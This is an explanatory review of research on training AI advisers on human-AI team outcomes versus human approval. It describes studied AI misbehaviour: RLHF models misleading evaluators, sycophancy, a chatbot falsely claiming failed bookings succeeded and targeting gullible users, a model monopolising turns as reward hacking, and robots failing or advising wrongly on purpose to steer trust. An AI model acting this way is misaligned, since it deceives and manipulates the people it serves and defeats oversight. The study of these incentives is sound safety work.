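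In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in open-ended conversation. They trained one assistant with a language model playing the user, and another with a simulator fitted to real users' messages. AI judges scored the conversations, so the reward was a form of approval, not a decision outcome. The first assistant earned higher scores with its simulated user, but in a study with 283 people it beat the untrained version in only 50.6% of comparisons, while the second won 58.1%. The first assistant also did much worse with the simulator fitted to real users, so swapping simulators is an easy way to look for warning signs before a trial with people.

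The 63.7% that real readers reached is good evidence that the hint writer didn't merely exploit its simulator. But this kind of trial reveals only the tricks that fail on people. If the model is usually right, hiding its verdict in adjectives makes real readers more accurate, so the trick looks like a success in the trial. The harm appears only on the texts that the model gets wrong.

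## What if the model controls when a person is informed or takes over?

Shu and colleagues' hint writer could choose its wording, but readers always saw the hints and made the decision. A system can also raise the team's score by choosing when the person sees its advice or gets to act.

### Showing advice only where it helps

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained a policy that decides for each case whether to show a person an AI's prediction. The person always makes the final decision. Let r₀(x) be the chance that a typical person gets case x wrong without the prediction, and r₁(x) the chance that they get it wrong with it. The value of information is

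VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

which is the drop in human error that showing the prediction causes. Information can be expensive to obtain, so the policy may show it on at most a share B of the cases.

The team's error rate is the average over all cases of r₀, or of r₀ − VoI where the policy shows the prediction. The best policy therefore shows predictions for the cases with the highest VoI first, until it uses up the budget or VoI falls to zero. In this invented example, each kind of email makes up a quarter of the cases.

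| Kind of email | People's errors without the prediction | Errors with it | VoI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | +30 |
| B | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| C | 25% | 40% | −15 |
| D | 5% | 8% | −3 |

People err in 25% of cases if they never see the prediction and 19.5% if they always do. If the prediction can be shown in only a quarter of cases, the best policy shows it only for A, which reduces errors to 17.5%. With no limit, the best policy shows it only for A and B, which reduces errors to 15%. A policy that helped people with the hardest emails first would go on to show it for C, where it would increase their errors.

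For C and D, the best policy withholds a genuine prediction because people would decide worse if they saw it. This can't happen with an ideal user, for whom full disclosure is best. Suppose that on C the AI is right 60% of the time, people alone are right 75% of the time, and people defer to the AI whenever they disagree with it. Seeing the prediction then lowers their accuracy to 60%. Telling them that the AI is right on only 60% of such emails might also solve the problem, and would leave them better informed. But Giacchetta and colleagues' policy can only show or hide the whole prediction, so the score rewards hiding it, whether or not that counts as manipulation.

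Nobody can judge the same email for the first time both with and without advice, so the researchers estimate VoI from different people who worked under the two conditions. Their estimate describes a typical person and may be wrong for a given individual. They also prove that a policy based on such estimates can do worse than never showing advice when it overestimates the value of advice that misleads people, though the size of the estimation errors limits how much worse.

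They tested the policy on records of earlier human decisions. In one dataset, people judging whether emails were fraudulent were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% when they always saw the AI's prediction. The learned policy reached about 81% with a budget of 30%. In the other dataset, people sorted blurry images into 16 categories, and the AI suggested a short list of labels. Advice helped nearly everywhere, raising accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the policy's best result was 86%.

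The gain from withholding is small in both datasets. The email test set contains 200 messages, so a two-point gain is four emails. The researchers repeated the test five times with different starting points for the model but the same emails, so the repeats don't show how much the result depends on those emails. Giacchetta and colleagues also describe an experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting defendants' risk before trial. One policy showed people an algorithm's score only when the score was predicted to be more accurate than their first estimate, and they did better than when they always saw it.

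### Advice that people did not ask for

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran one study on each task, with 545 new participants in total. Each person classified 20 items. Half decided when to request the AI's advice, and the learned policy decided for the other half. The limit on advice was 6 or 14 items. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

| | Images, person asks | Images, policy decides | Emails, person asks | Emails, policy decides |
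|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 77% | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| Advice followed when shown | 93% | 91% | 96% | 85% |
| Trust rating, out of 5 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 3.32 | 3.04 |

The policy's advantage on images is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but it may come from the amount of advice. Participants who had to ask used, on average, only 3.7 of their 6 requests or 6.0 of their 14, whereas the policy showed advice on 6 or 14 images. The researchers also told them that if participants tied for the bonus, whoever made fewer requests would win. Since advice on images usually helps, seeing more of it would raise accuracy even if the policy chose the images badly. The studies had no group that always saw advice or saw it on random items, so they can't show whether withholding it improved anyone's decisions.

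On emails, people followed advice significantly less when the policy chose to show it than when they asked for it. The gap on images could be due to chance (p = 0.084). Giacchetta and colleagues point to psychological evidence that people value outcomes they chose themselves more highly. The explanation may be simpler: people probably ask for advice when they are unsure, which makes them more likely to follow it, while the policy also shows advice to people who have already made up their minds. The researchers compared the two groups on the same emails, but that doesn't make the people equally unsure, and they say their studies were not designed to find the cause.

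The message that participants saw when the policy withheld advice may also have mattered. It read that the AI had determined that assistance was "not required". This was misleading for some emails, including four of the 15 that each participant in the low-budget group judged without advice. Earlier readers had been more accurate on those four with advice, but the policy withheld it because its estimate of the advice's value was wrong or because the budget had run out. A reader who took the message literally might have checked these emails less carefully.

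The records the policy was based on could not show any of these reactions, because people in the earlier email study saw a prediction on either every email or none. The method also assumes that a person's response to a case depends only on what they see for that case. When a system shows advice selectively, people can also react to the selection. In principle, this could help them, since the advice shown on the emails the policy picked was wrong only about 6% of the time, and someone who knew this could sensibly follow nearly all of it. But participants got no feedback that would have let them learn this.

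Giacchetta and colleagues calculated that if the AI's prediction had replaced the person's answer wherever the policy showed the prediction, accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82% (p = 0.004). This is not significantly better than the 83% accuracy of people who asked for advice themselves.

### Deciding alone

Replacing the person's answer in this way lets the AI decide some cases alone, as a system that learns to defer does, and the person's judgment has no effect on those cases. In the first section's invented example, the clinician followed the more accurate model only half the time, and the team got 77.5 scans in 100 right. An adviser can raise that figure only by becoming more accurate or by changing how the clinician relies on it. A system that may decide alone can get 85 right, the model's own score, by keeping every scan. It is therefore rewarded for bypassing the clinician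 and gains nothing from appearing more certain. But the clinician can't catch errors on the scans it keeps. If the training data make clinicians look less accurate than they are, the system will keep scans it should hand over, and it will collect no new readings that could correct the mistake. On the scans it does hand over, the incentive to steer the clinician returns if the system also shows a recommendation.

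### Taking turns with a weaker partner

Deferral settles who decides a case before anyone starts on it, but in longer tasks control can pass back and forth. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) trains a strong language model to write solutions jointly with a weaker one that never changes. A coin flip at each new word determines which model writes it. If the final answer is right, training makes the strong model more likely to write that way again. The strong model therefore scores well only if the weak one can continue its text without ruining the solution.

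West and colleagues tried this on school maths problems with a strong model that had learned a special notation for calculations, which its weak partner did not use. The notation appeared in 99% of the strong model's solutions before training and in none after 20 training steps. The strong model's accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33%, while the weak model's was 24%. When they trained the strong model in the same way without a partner, it still used the notation in 99% of its solutions, so the change came from training with the partner. However, the main experiments also trained the strong model to reproduce the words its partner had written in successful solutions, so some of the change may be imitation.

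Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, removed this imitation by training the strong model only on its own words. Its partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training. After training the strong model on competition maths, they had the two models take turns writing the reasoning, one step at a time. The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct attempt out of four.

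| How the strong model was trained | Alone | Taking turns with the weak model | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on its own solutions | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| The same, with a strong penalty for departing from the weak model | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The tandem-trained model performed almost as well with the weak model as it did alone, and its solo performance was about as good as that of the model with ordinary training. Penalising every departure from the weak model also made teamwork smoother, but it lowered solo accuracy by more than five points.

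### Keeping the turn

Rewarding only the joint answer also gives the strong model an incentive to keep the weak one from writing. Suppose a solution takes ten sentences, and a coin flip after each sentence decides which model writes next. Each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a fatal error if the weak model writes it and a 1% chance if the strong model does. If the strong model writes the first sentence and coin flips decide who writes the rest, the models succeed 75% of the time. If the strong model instead joins all ten sentences with semicolons, it avoids the coin flips and succeeds 90% of the time.

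Jiao and colleagues call this danger reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and they expect it to get worse as the strong model improves. So they kept the word-by-word schedule, reasoning that a model can hardly avoid starting new words without ruining its prose. Switching in the middle of words would be even harder to avoid, but it would break up the text before it made sense.

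This defence can fail in mathematical writing, because a long formula may contain no spaces and so no new words. Jiao and colleagues added a second rule that forces another coin flip after 32 tokens (the short pieces of text that models write) without a new word. They write that this limit "prevented monopoly behaviour in our early rollouts", the only hint that they saw a model hold on to its turn. They give no figures and don't say whether a model had learned to do this or whether long formulas had produced the long turns. They report no training run with sentence-level switching, so the claim that a model would learn to avoid ending sentences is plausible but not shown by their results. West and colleagues also state that random turns keep the strong model from learning tricks, but don't test this.

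### From a frozen model to a person

Neither experiment involved people, and the weak model differs from a person in ways that matter for reliance. It has to write when the coin flip gives it the turn, and it can't ignore or lose trust in its partner, tire of checking, or notice that it is getting fewer turns. The trivia players described earlier could mute an AI teammate they thought was wrong, and a person who felt shut out of a task could similarly take back control. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a model trained with people would affect how much they follow it.

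The two models' success together also doesn't show that the weak one understands the strong one. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be dividing the work, correcting each other's errors or reasoning partly on their own. Training made the strong model's text easier for the weak model to predict word by word, but the weak model was an earlier copy of the strong one, so it was especially well placed to predict that text. Neither team tested whether the weak model could spot a mistake in the strong one's reasoning, which a human supervisor would need to do. West and colleagues warn that text that is easier to continue could also be more persuasive in undesirable contexts.

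The incentive to keep the turn probably still applies, since it requires only that the partner sometimes makes things worse and that the model's own output determines when the partner is consulted. For example, an AI agent might have to ask for approval before any action it labels as risky. If its reward depends on finishing the task, and the person sometimes blocks actions that would have worked, the agent scores higher by labelling fewer actions as risky. Switching word by word wouldn't fix this, because people can't take over in the middle of a sentence, only at natural stopping points such as the end of a step. Jiao and colleagues tested their finished model with such handoffs because they are realistic, but didn't use them in training because a model could learn to avoid them.

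## How does scoring results differ from scoring approval?

The methods described so far mostly score what happens after someone acts on a model's output. Chatbot developers commonly score what people think of the output instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. Training then adjusts the chatbot to raise the predicted rating. Both kinds of score depend on a person's response, so both can reward a model for influencing that person. But a team objective also compares the person's decision with the correct answer.

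For a question with two possible answers, the two scores differ only when the model is wrong:

| Model's answer | What the person does | Approval score | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Rejects it | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepts it | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model adopts a more assured tone, and people accept its answers in ten more cases out of 100, whether or not the answers are right. Its approval score rises by ten points. If p is the share of its answers that are right, its team score changes by 10 × (2p − 1) points. That is a gain of eight points for a model that is right 90% of the time, no change at 50%, and a loss of four points at 30%. So a team objective still rewards an accurate model for being more persuasive in general, but it rewards the model more if it persuades people only when its answers are right.

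People may not prefer the help that is most useful to them. Shu and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the decision aid that helped people most got the least favourable ratings.

### Training on approval and training on correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model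 had produced them.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on chatbot users' preferences between answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

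| What the training rewarded | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

The models' own correctness barely improved. The last column shows what a team objective would have scored, which fell in all three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up right less often than chance. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

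In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training the models on correctness rather than approval. An answer earned a reward only if it was right, and a program only if it passed all the tests for its problem (34 on average). Evaluators judged outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under approval training.

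This is the most direct evidence that checking against the truth removes much of the reward for misleading people. But the reward in the appendix was a standalone objective, since it scored the model's answer and not the evaluator's decision. It also didn't teach the model to explain itself. On the reading task, its arguments were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to say they were unsure. A team objective would reward better arguments, along with anything else that leads people to the right answer.

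Shu and colleagues' trial came closer to comparing approval with a team objective. Readers did worst with hints from the model trained on an AI judge's preferences. When an AI had written the text, that judge preferred hints implying a human author in over 83% of cases. People might have preferred different hints than the AI judge did.

#### A flaw in the reading experiment

The reading results probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens, although passages average about 5,000. By their estimate, at least 86% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a model can do little to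 raise its reward except argue well.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with chatbot users' preferences as the reward, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They report that the original team regards the limited information as a realistic part of the design, since human evaluators work with it too.

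Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would still accept the improved model's wrong answers. They also did not retrain on the programming task, where the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, or rerun the comparison with training on correctness. They agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often standard training leads models to do so. The danger is probably greatest when neither the model nor its judges can find the right answer.

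### Why approval can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when approval training makes a chatbot agree more often with users' false beliefs. In their idealised account, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The variable r is the reply's predicted rating, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high ratings.

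Suppose a user states a false belief, replies that agree with it are rated one point higher than replies that correct it, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A chatbot that agreed 20% of the time before training agrees about 40% of the time afterward. One that agreed 1% of the time agrees a little under 3% of the time, so training raises agreement by fewer percentage points when the model already corrects the belief reliably.

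The gap in ratings comes from the people who compared the replies. If they tend to favour replies that share the user's view, the reward model learns to do the same. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such gaps were common and predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from rising. But the gap doesn't always favour agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful.

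A reward for correct decisions normally reverses the gap between agreeing and correcting, because a user will probably decide wrongly if the chatbot confirms their false belief. If agreeing scored one point lower than correcting, agreement in the example would fall from 20% to 8%. However, agreeing can increase the reward under Amin and colleagues' rule if it makes people follow the model more on other cases.

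### Training on users' ratings

RLHF usually relies on paid annotators, about whom the model generally knows nothing. Companies can also train on ratings from their own users, and then the conversation can reveal who is giving the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four situations: therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice on a risky decision, and political questions. Language models played the users and rated the replies, and another language model wrote the users' backgrounds.

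Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence if they rewarded it for doing so. It often claimed success when a booking failed, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings when told about it.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users open to this kind of manipulation. These users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

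Attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on standard tests. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue it is plausible that a small minority of real users are like this, and that even so few may be enough for training to exploit them.

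OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

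Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because it relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage, and people who enjoy flattery will also like it in a trial. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

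### What carries over to a team objective

If the score depends on whether the user has a ticket, a team objective does not reward a model for telling the user that a failed booking succeeded. This is the main difference from scoring approval. The other lessons partly apply here.

A model trained on team results can also learn to treat people differently if it has information about them. Exploiting a gullible user raises the score under approval training, whereas leading that user to a worse decision lowers it under a team objective, provided that the human response model predicts the user's reaction correctly. But the response model may have little data on a small group. If 2% of the people in Shu and colleagues' first dataset had reacted to hints in an unusual way, they would have supplied only about 425 decisions. The researchers' simulator also had no information about who was reading,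 so it could neither reward targeting nor detect that a hint misled a particular group.

Shapira and colleagues' mathematics applies to any fixed reward and any measurable behaviour, so it still holds if a developer replaces the ratings with predicted team scores. Suppose a model sometimes overstates its confidence before training. If its overconfident outputs have higher predicted team scores on average than its honest ones for the same case, light training will make overstatement more common.

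With stronger training, a few outputs with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.5, while 99 out of 100 agreeing replies score 0 and the other scores 10. Agreeing replies score lower on average, and weak training (β = 0.1) makes them rarer. With stronger training (β = 1), the rare high-scoring reply outweighs all the others, and the chatbot agrees much more often. This is less of a problem when the reward is a predicted chance of a correct decision, which cannot exceed 100%. Shu and colleagues' reward, for example, never exceeds 1, whereas a learned rating may have no upper limit.

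The GPT-4o episode shows why a developer should not test a model only on the signal used to train it. When a model is trained on team results, a trial with real people, such as Shu and colleagues', provides a separate check. Blocking one form of influence may also leave the incentive for others. The booking assistant switched from lying to discouragement, and a hint writer forbidden to state a verdict can similarly imply one through its choice of adjectives.

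### When the truth is missing, late or incomplete

The advantage of a team objective depends on having a correct answer to compare decisions with. Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone learns that answer. When a lender turns an applicant away, for example, no one finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. In an invented example, 80 of 100 applicants would repay, and a loan officer follows the model's recommendations.

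| | Model that recommends many loans | Model that recommends few loans |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved loans that are repaid | 72 | 38 |
| Score on approved loans only | 90% | 95% |
| Right decisions among all 100 applicants | 84 | 56 |

If the developer scores only the approved loans, the model that steers the officer towards refusal looks better, although it leads to many more wrong decisions. The data leave out the 42 good applicants whom the officer turns away. This happens even though the developer is scoring real outcomes rather than approval ratings.

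Outcomes may also arrive too late, so developers are tempted to score an early sign of success instead. In Williams and colleagues' experiment on risky decisions, simulated users who went ahead with a harmful choice had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences of the choice. A team objective that counted a decision as good because the person was pleased with it the next day would create the same incentive.

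Shortly after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announces the company's plan to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This may reveal harms that users notice later, but it still measures satisfaction, and users may never discover that some advice was wrong.

A reward based on incomplete tests can fail in the same way as one based on human approval. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing two easy tests. This training made evaluators accept far more wrong programs. When the researchers used all the tests for the reward instead, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. A computer scored the programs under both rewards, which differed in how thorough the tests were.

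In many fields, the correct answer is a human judgment. If the people who supply the answers have seen the model's output, scoring team results can turn back into scoring approval. Suppose a hospital treats the radiologist's final report as the truth, and the radiologist writes it after seeing the program's rating. Whenever the program persuades the radiologist to accept a wrong rating, the score counts the decision as correct. If evaluators like those in the first row of Wen and colleagues' results had supplied the answers after reading the model's arguments, about 65% of the wrong answers in that comparison would have counted as right.

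Human judgments can still be used to check an AI's output if people make them without seeing that output. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from several people who worked without a time limit, and the dataset already contained those answers before the models wrote any arguments. A hospital could similarly ask a second radiologist to read a sample of scans without seeing the program's rating, though this would take up that radiologist's time.

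## What changes when the same person uses the model many times?

When a radiologist works with the same program for a year, each rating affects how the radiologist reads the current scan and how readily they follow the program later. If the training objective adds up results over the whole year, it can reward a rating that worsens today's result when the radiologist's greater reliance later more than makes up for the loss.

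In this invented example, a clinician sees 100 scans a week and reads 70% of them correctly alone. The model is right on 95% of the 80 clear scans. It is right on half of the other 20, which an honest model marks as doubtful. The clinician reads the doubtful scans alone and follows the model on half of the rest. If the model presented every answer as certain in the first week, the clinician would follow half of the doubtful answers too, and the team would read two fewer scans correctly. But suppose that a week of this raises the clinician's reliance on unmarked answers from 50% to 80%, while a week of marking doubtful scans leaves it unchanged.

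| | Honest in both weeks | False certainty in week 1, honest in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions in week 1 | 80 | 78 |
| Reliance on clear scans in week 2 | 50% | 80% |
| Right decisions in week 2 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 160 | 164 |

Each extra point of reliance is worth a fifth of a scan per week. False certainty produces a net gain if it raises reliance by more than ten points for one later week, or by more than one point for ten later weeks. Repeated use strengthens the incentive for false certainty because the loss occurs once and the gain recurs every week.

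The example assumes that the clinician doesn't find out which answers were wrong. If the clinician found out quickly, the model's confident mistakes might lower reliance to 40%. There would then be 78 right decisions in the second week and 156 in total, so honesty would score higher. A longer horizon can therefore reward or penalise honesty, depending on how soon people learn which answers were wrong.

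If the score covers only the current decision, training does not reward a model for changing how much the person relies on it later. On the first week alone, the honest model scores higher, 80 to 78. Such a score can still reward the model for influencing the current decision, as the earlier sections showed. Amin and colleagues' team loss averages over single cases, but it already includes the effect of contradictions on reliance elsewhere, so it does not cover only the current decision.

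### Hidden incentives

Developers can score every decision separately and still end up with a model that builds trust for later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how this happens. The shift in the title is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better. It can also do so by changing its readers, or driving some away, until the remaining ones are easier to predict.

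They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. In the two-week example, the incentive for false certainty is present because false certainty adds four right decisions, but the incentive stays hidden if developers score the learner scan by scan.

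The researchers built very simple tests to find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. An agent that counts only the current round should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test, because its training has been influenced by effects on future rounds that the designers meant to exclude.

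Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner's own updates still counted only the current round, but replacement favoured learners that had set themselves up for good rounds.

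Agents sometimes failed even when selection followed every round, so a longer view is not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. An agent's move usually matches its move in the last round, so cooperating mostly earns 0 and defecting mostly earns −0.5. Cooperation then looks better, although defecting would earn more whatever the agent did in the last round. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made this mistake in 10 of 30 runs without any selection among learners, but only when the researchers gave it an unusual starting point. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

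They also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article, where seeing an article on a topic always increases a reader's interest in it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the finding is that population-based training increased it. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, it led to more drift only for those that were right more than 60% of the time.

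The proposed remedy moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner invests in the future, the next one gets the benefit. This brought cooperation down to near its normal level in most versions of the simple tests. It didn't work in the news simulation, where the copies became different enough to need different recommendations.

The mechanism in these experiments carries over easily to models that advise people, though none of the experiments involved one. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an adviser scan by scan, gives each to its own group of clinicians for two weeks, and keeps the version whose clinicians did best. In the example above, the developer would keep the version with false certainty, by 164 to 160, even though no training score rewarded false certainty. Training on usage records could have the same effect, because a version that overstated its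 confidence last week would be credited with this week's higher reliance.

### Whose judgement should count?

When the score comes from a person's clicks or ratings, a system that changes the person also changes the standard it is judged by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by giving the person a "cognitive state" that the system's actions can change. This state covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

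One definition of influence compares how the state develops with how it would develop if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the state develop differently. This covers good influence as well as bad, since a tutor who teaches well also changes what a student believes. If the state includes trust, almost any useful adviser would meet the definition, because good advice raises trust. The definition therefore identifies steering, but a further test is needed to tell which steering is harmful.

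In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first showing scores −100 because he dislikes them, but it turns him into a believer, and each later showing scores +100. Two showings total 0 and three total +100, but by Bob's original judgement those three are worth −300. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person whose way of judging can change once, irreversibly. If the best long-run average score is clearly higher after the change than without it, then adding up the person's judgements over a long enough period always rewards causing the change.

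Shortening the period doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a recommender with a one-step horizon has an incentive to show it, while one with a longer horizon may not. The same reversal occurs in the two-week example, where quick feedback made honesty the better policy.

They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should maximise.

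| Judgement that counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so even one-step manipulation pays |
| The person's at the start | Locks in early wishes that the person might outgrow |
| The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
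| The person's at each moment, allowing only policies that leave its development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| The person's immediate reaction only | Rewards clickbait |
| One judgement that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| All judgements the person could come to hold, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |

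Scoring the system by the person's starting judgement doesn't remove the incentive either. In another example, Derek wants to become a poet, and the system maximises the score by encouraging him. He becomes one and hates it, but the system keeps him there because his original wish still sets the score. The examples are tiny and use numbers the researchers chose, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

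A team objective avoids much of this when the correct answer doesn't depend on the person, as when a radiologist is looking for a tumour. But the payoffs can still change with the person. The effort cost in Bansal and colleagues' formula is the person's own, and it may rise from 0.1 to 0.5 if a year of accepting answers makes checking tiresome. As the earlier arithmetic showed, accepting an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses 0.3 per case compared with checking when the effort cost is 0.1, and gains 0.1 when it is 0.5. A developer who updates the effort cost from recent behaviour would therefore count the person's greater reliance as an improvement.

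### Planning around trust

Exploiting trust requires predicting it, which researchers have done with modest amounts of data. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a person and a robot arm clear a table of three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in. The robot earned three points for clearing the glass and lost nine for breaking it. Stepping in earned nothing, so it made sense to let the robot take the glass only if it was more than 75% likely to succeed.

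The researchers used the choices and trust ratings of 222 online participants to estimate how trust changes after a success, a failure or an intervention, and how it affects the decision to step in. They then computed the robot plan that would maximize the team's total score, treating trust as a hidden state. Under this plan, the robot started with the bottles, where a failure carried no penalty, and left the glass until last. A robot whose plan ignored trust picked up the glass first because it was worth the most.

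In a test with 201 new online participants, the trust-based plan earned significantly more (p = 0.006), and people stepped in 31% less often for the glass. In a test with 20 people and a real robot, participants stepped in 71% less often. The robot never failed in these trials, so people were right to let it take the glass. The plan steered people's reliance, but the robot and the people shared an objective and the result was good.

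The plan changed when the researchers assumed that the robot would break the glass nine times out of ten, let it fail on purpose, and lowered the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3. If the person let the robot take the can, which suggested high trust, the computed plan was to drop the bottles deliberately so that the person would step in before it reached the glass. In simulation, this plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The researchers didn't try deliberate failures on people, and their robot couldn't talk. An adviser that can state low confidence can lower someone's reliance more honestly, without failing on purpose.

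People who have come to trust a system may also accept behaviour they would otherwise question. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes a robot that earns trust early and later uses it to act more efficiently in ways its human partner may not understand.

How the plan treats trust depends heavily on how people are assumed to respond. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a person on whether to wear heavy protective gear. The robot is scored on injuries and lost time. In one version, distrustful people ignore the robot and use their own judgement, and the best plan is to give honest advice. In the other, distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot recommends, and the best plan is to give deliberately wrong advice when trust is low. The robot even pushes people with moderate trust towards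 distrust, because a failure lowers trust faster than a success raises it.

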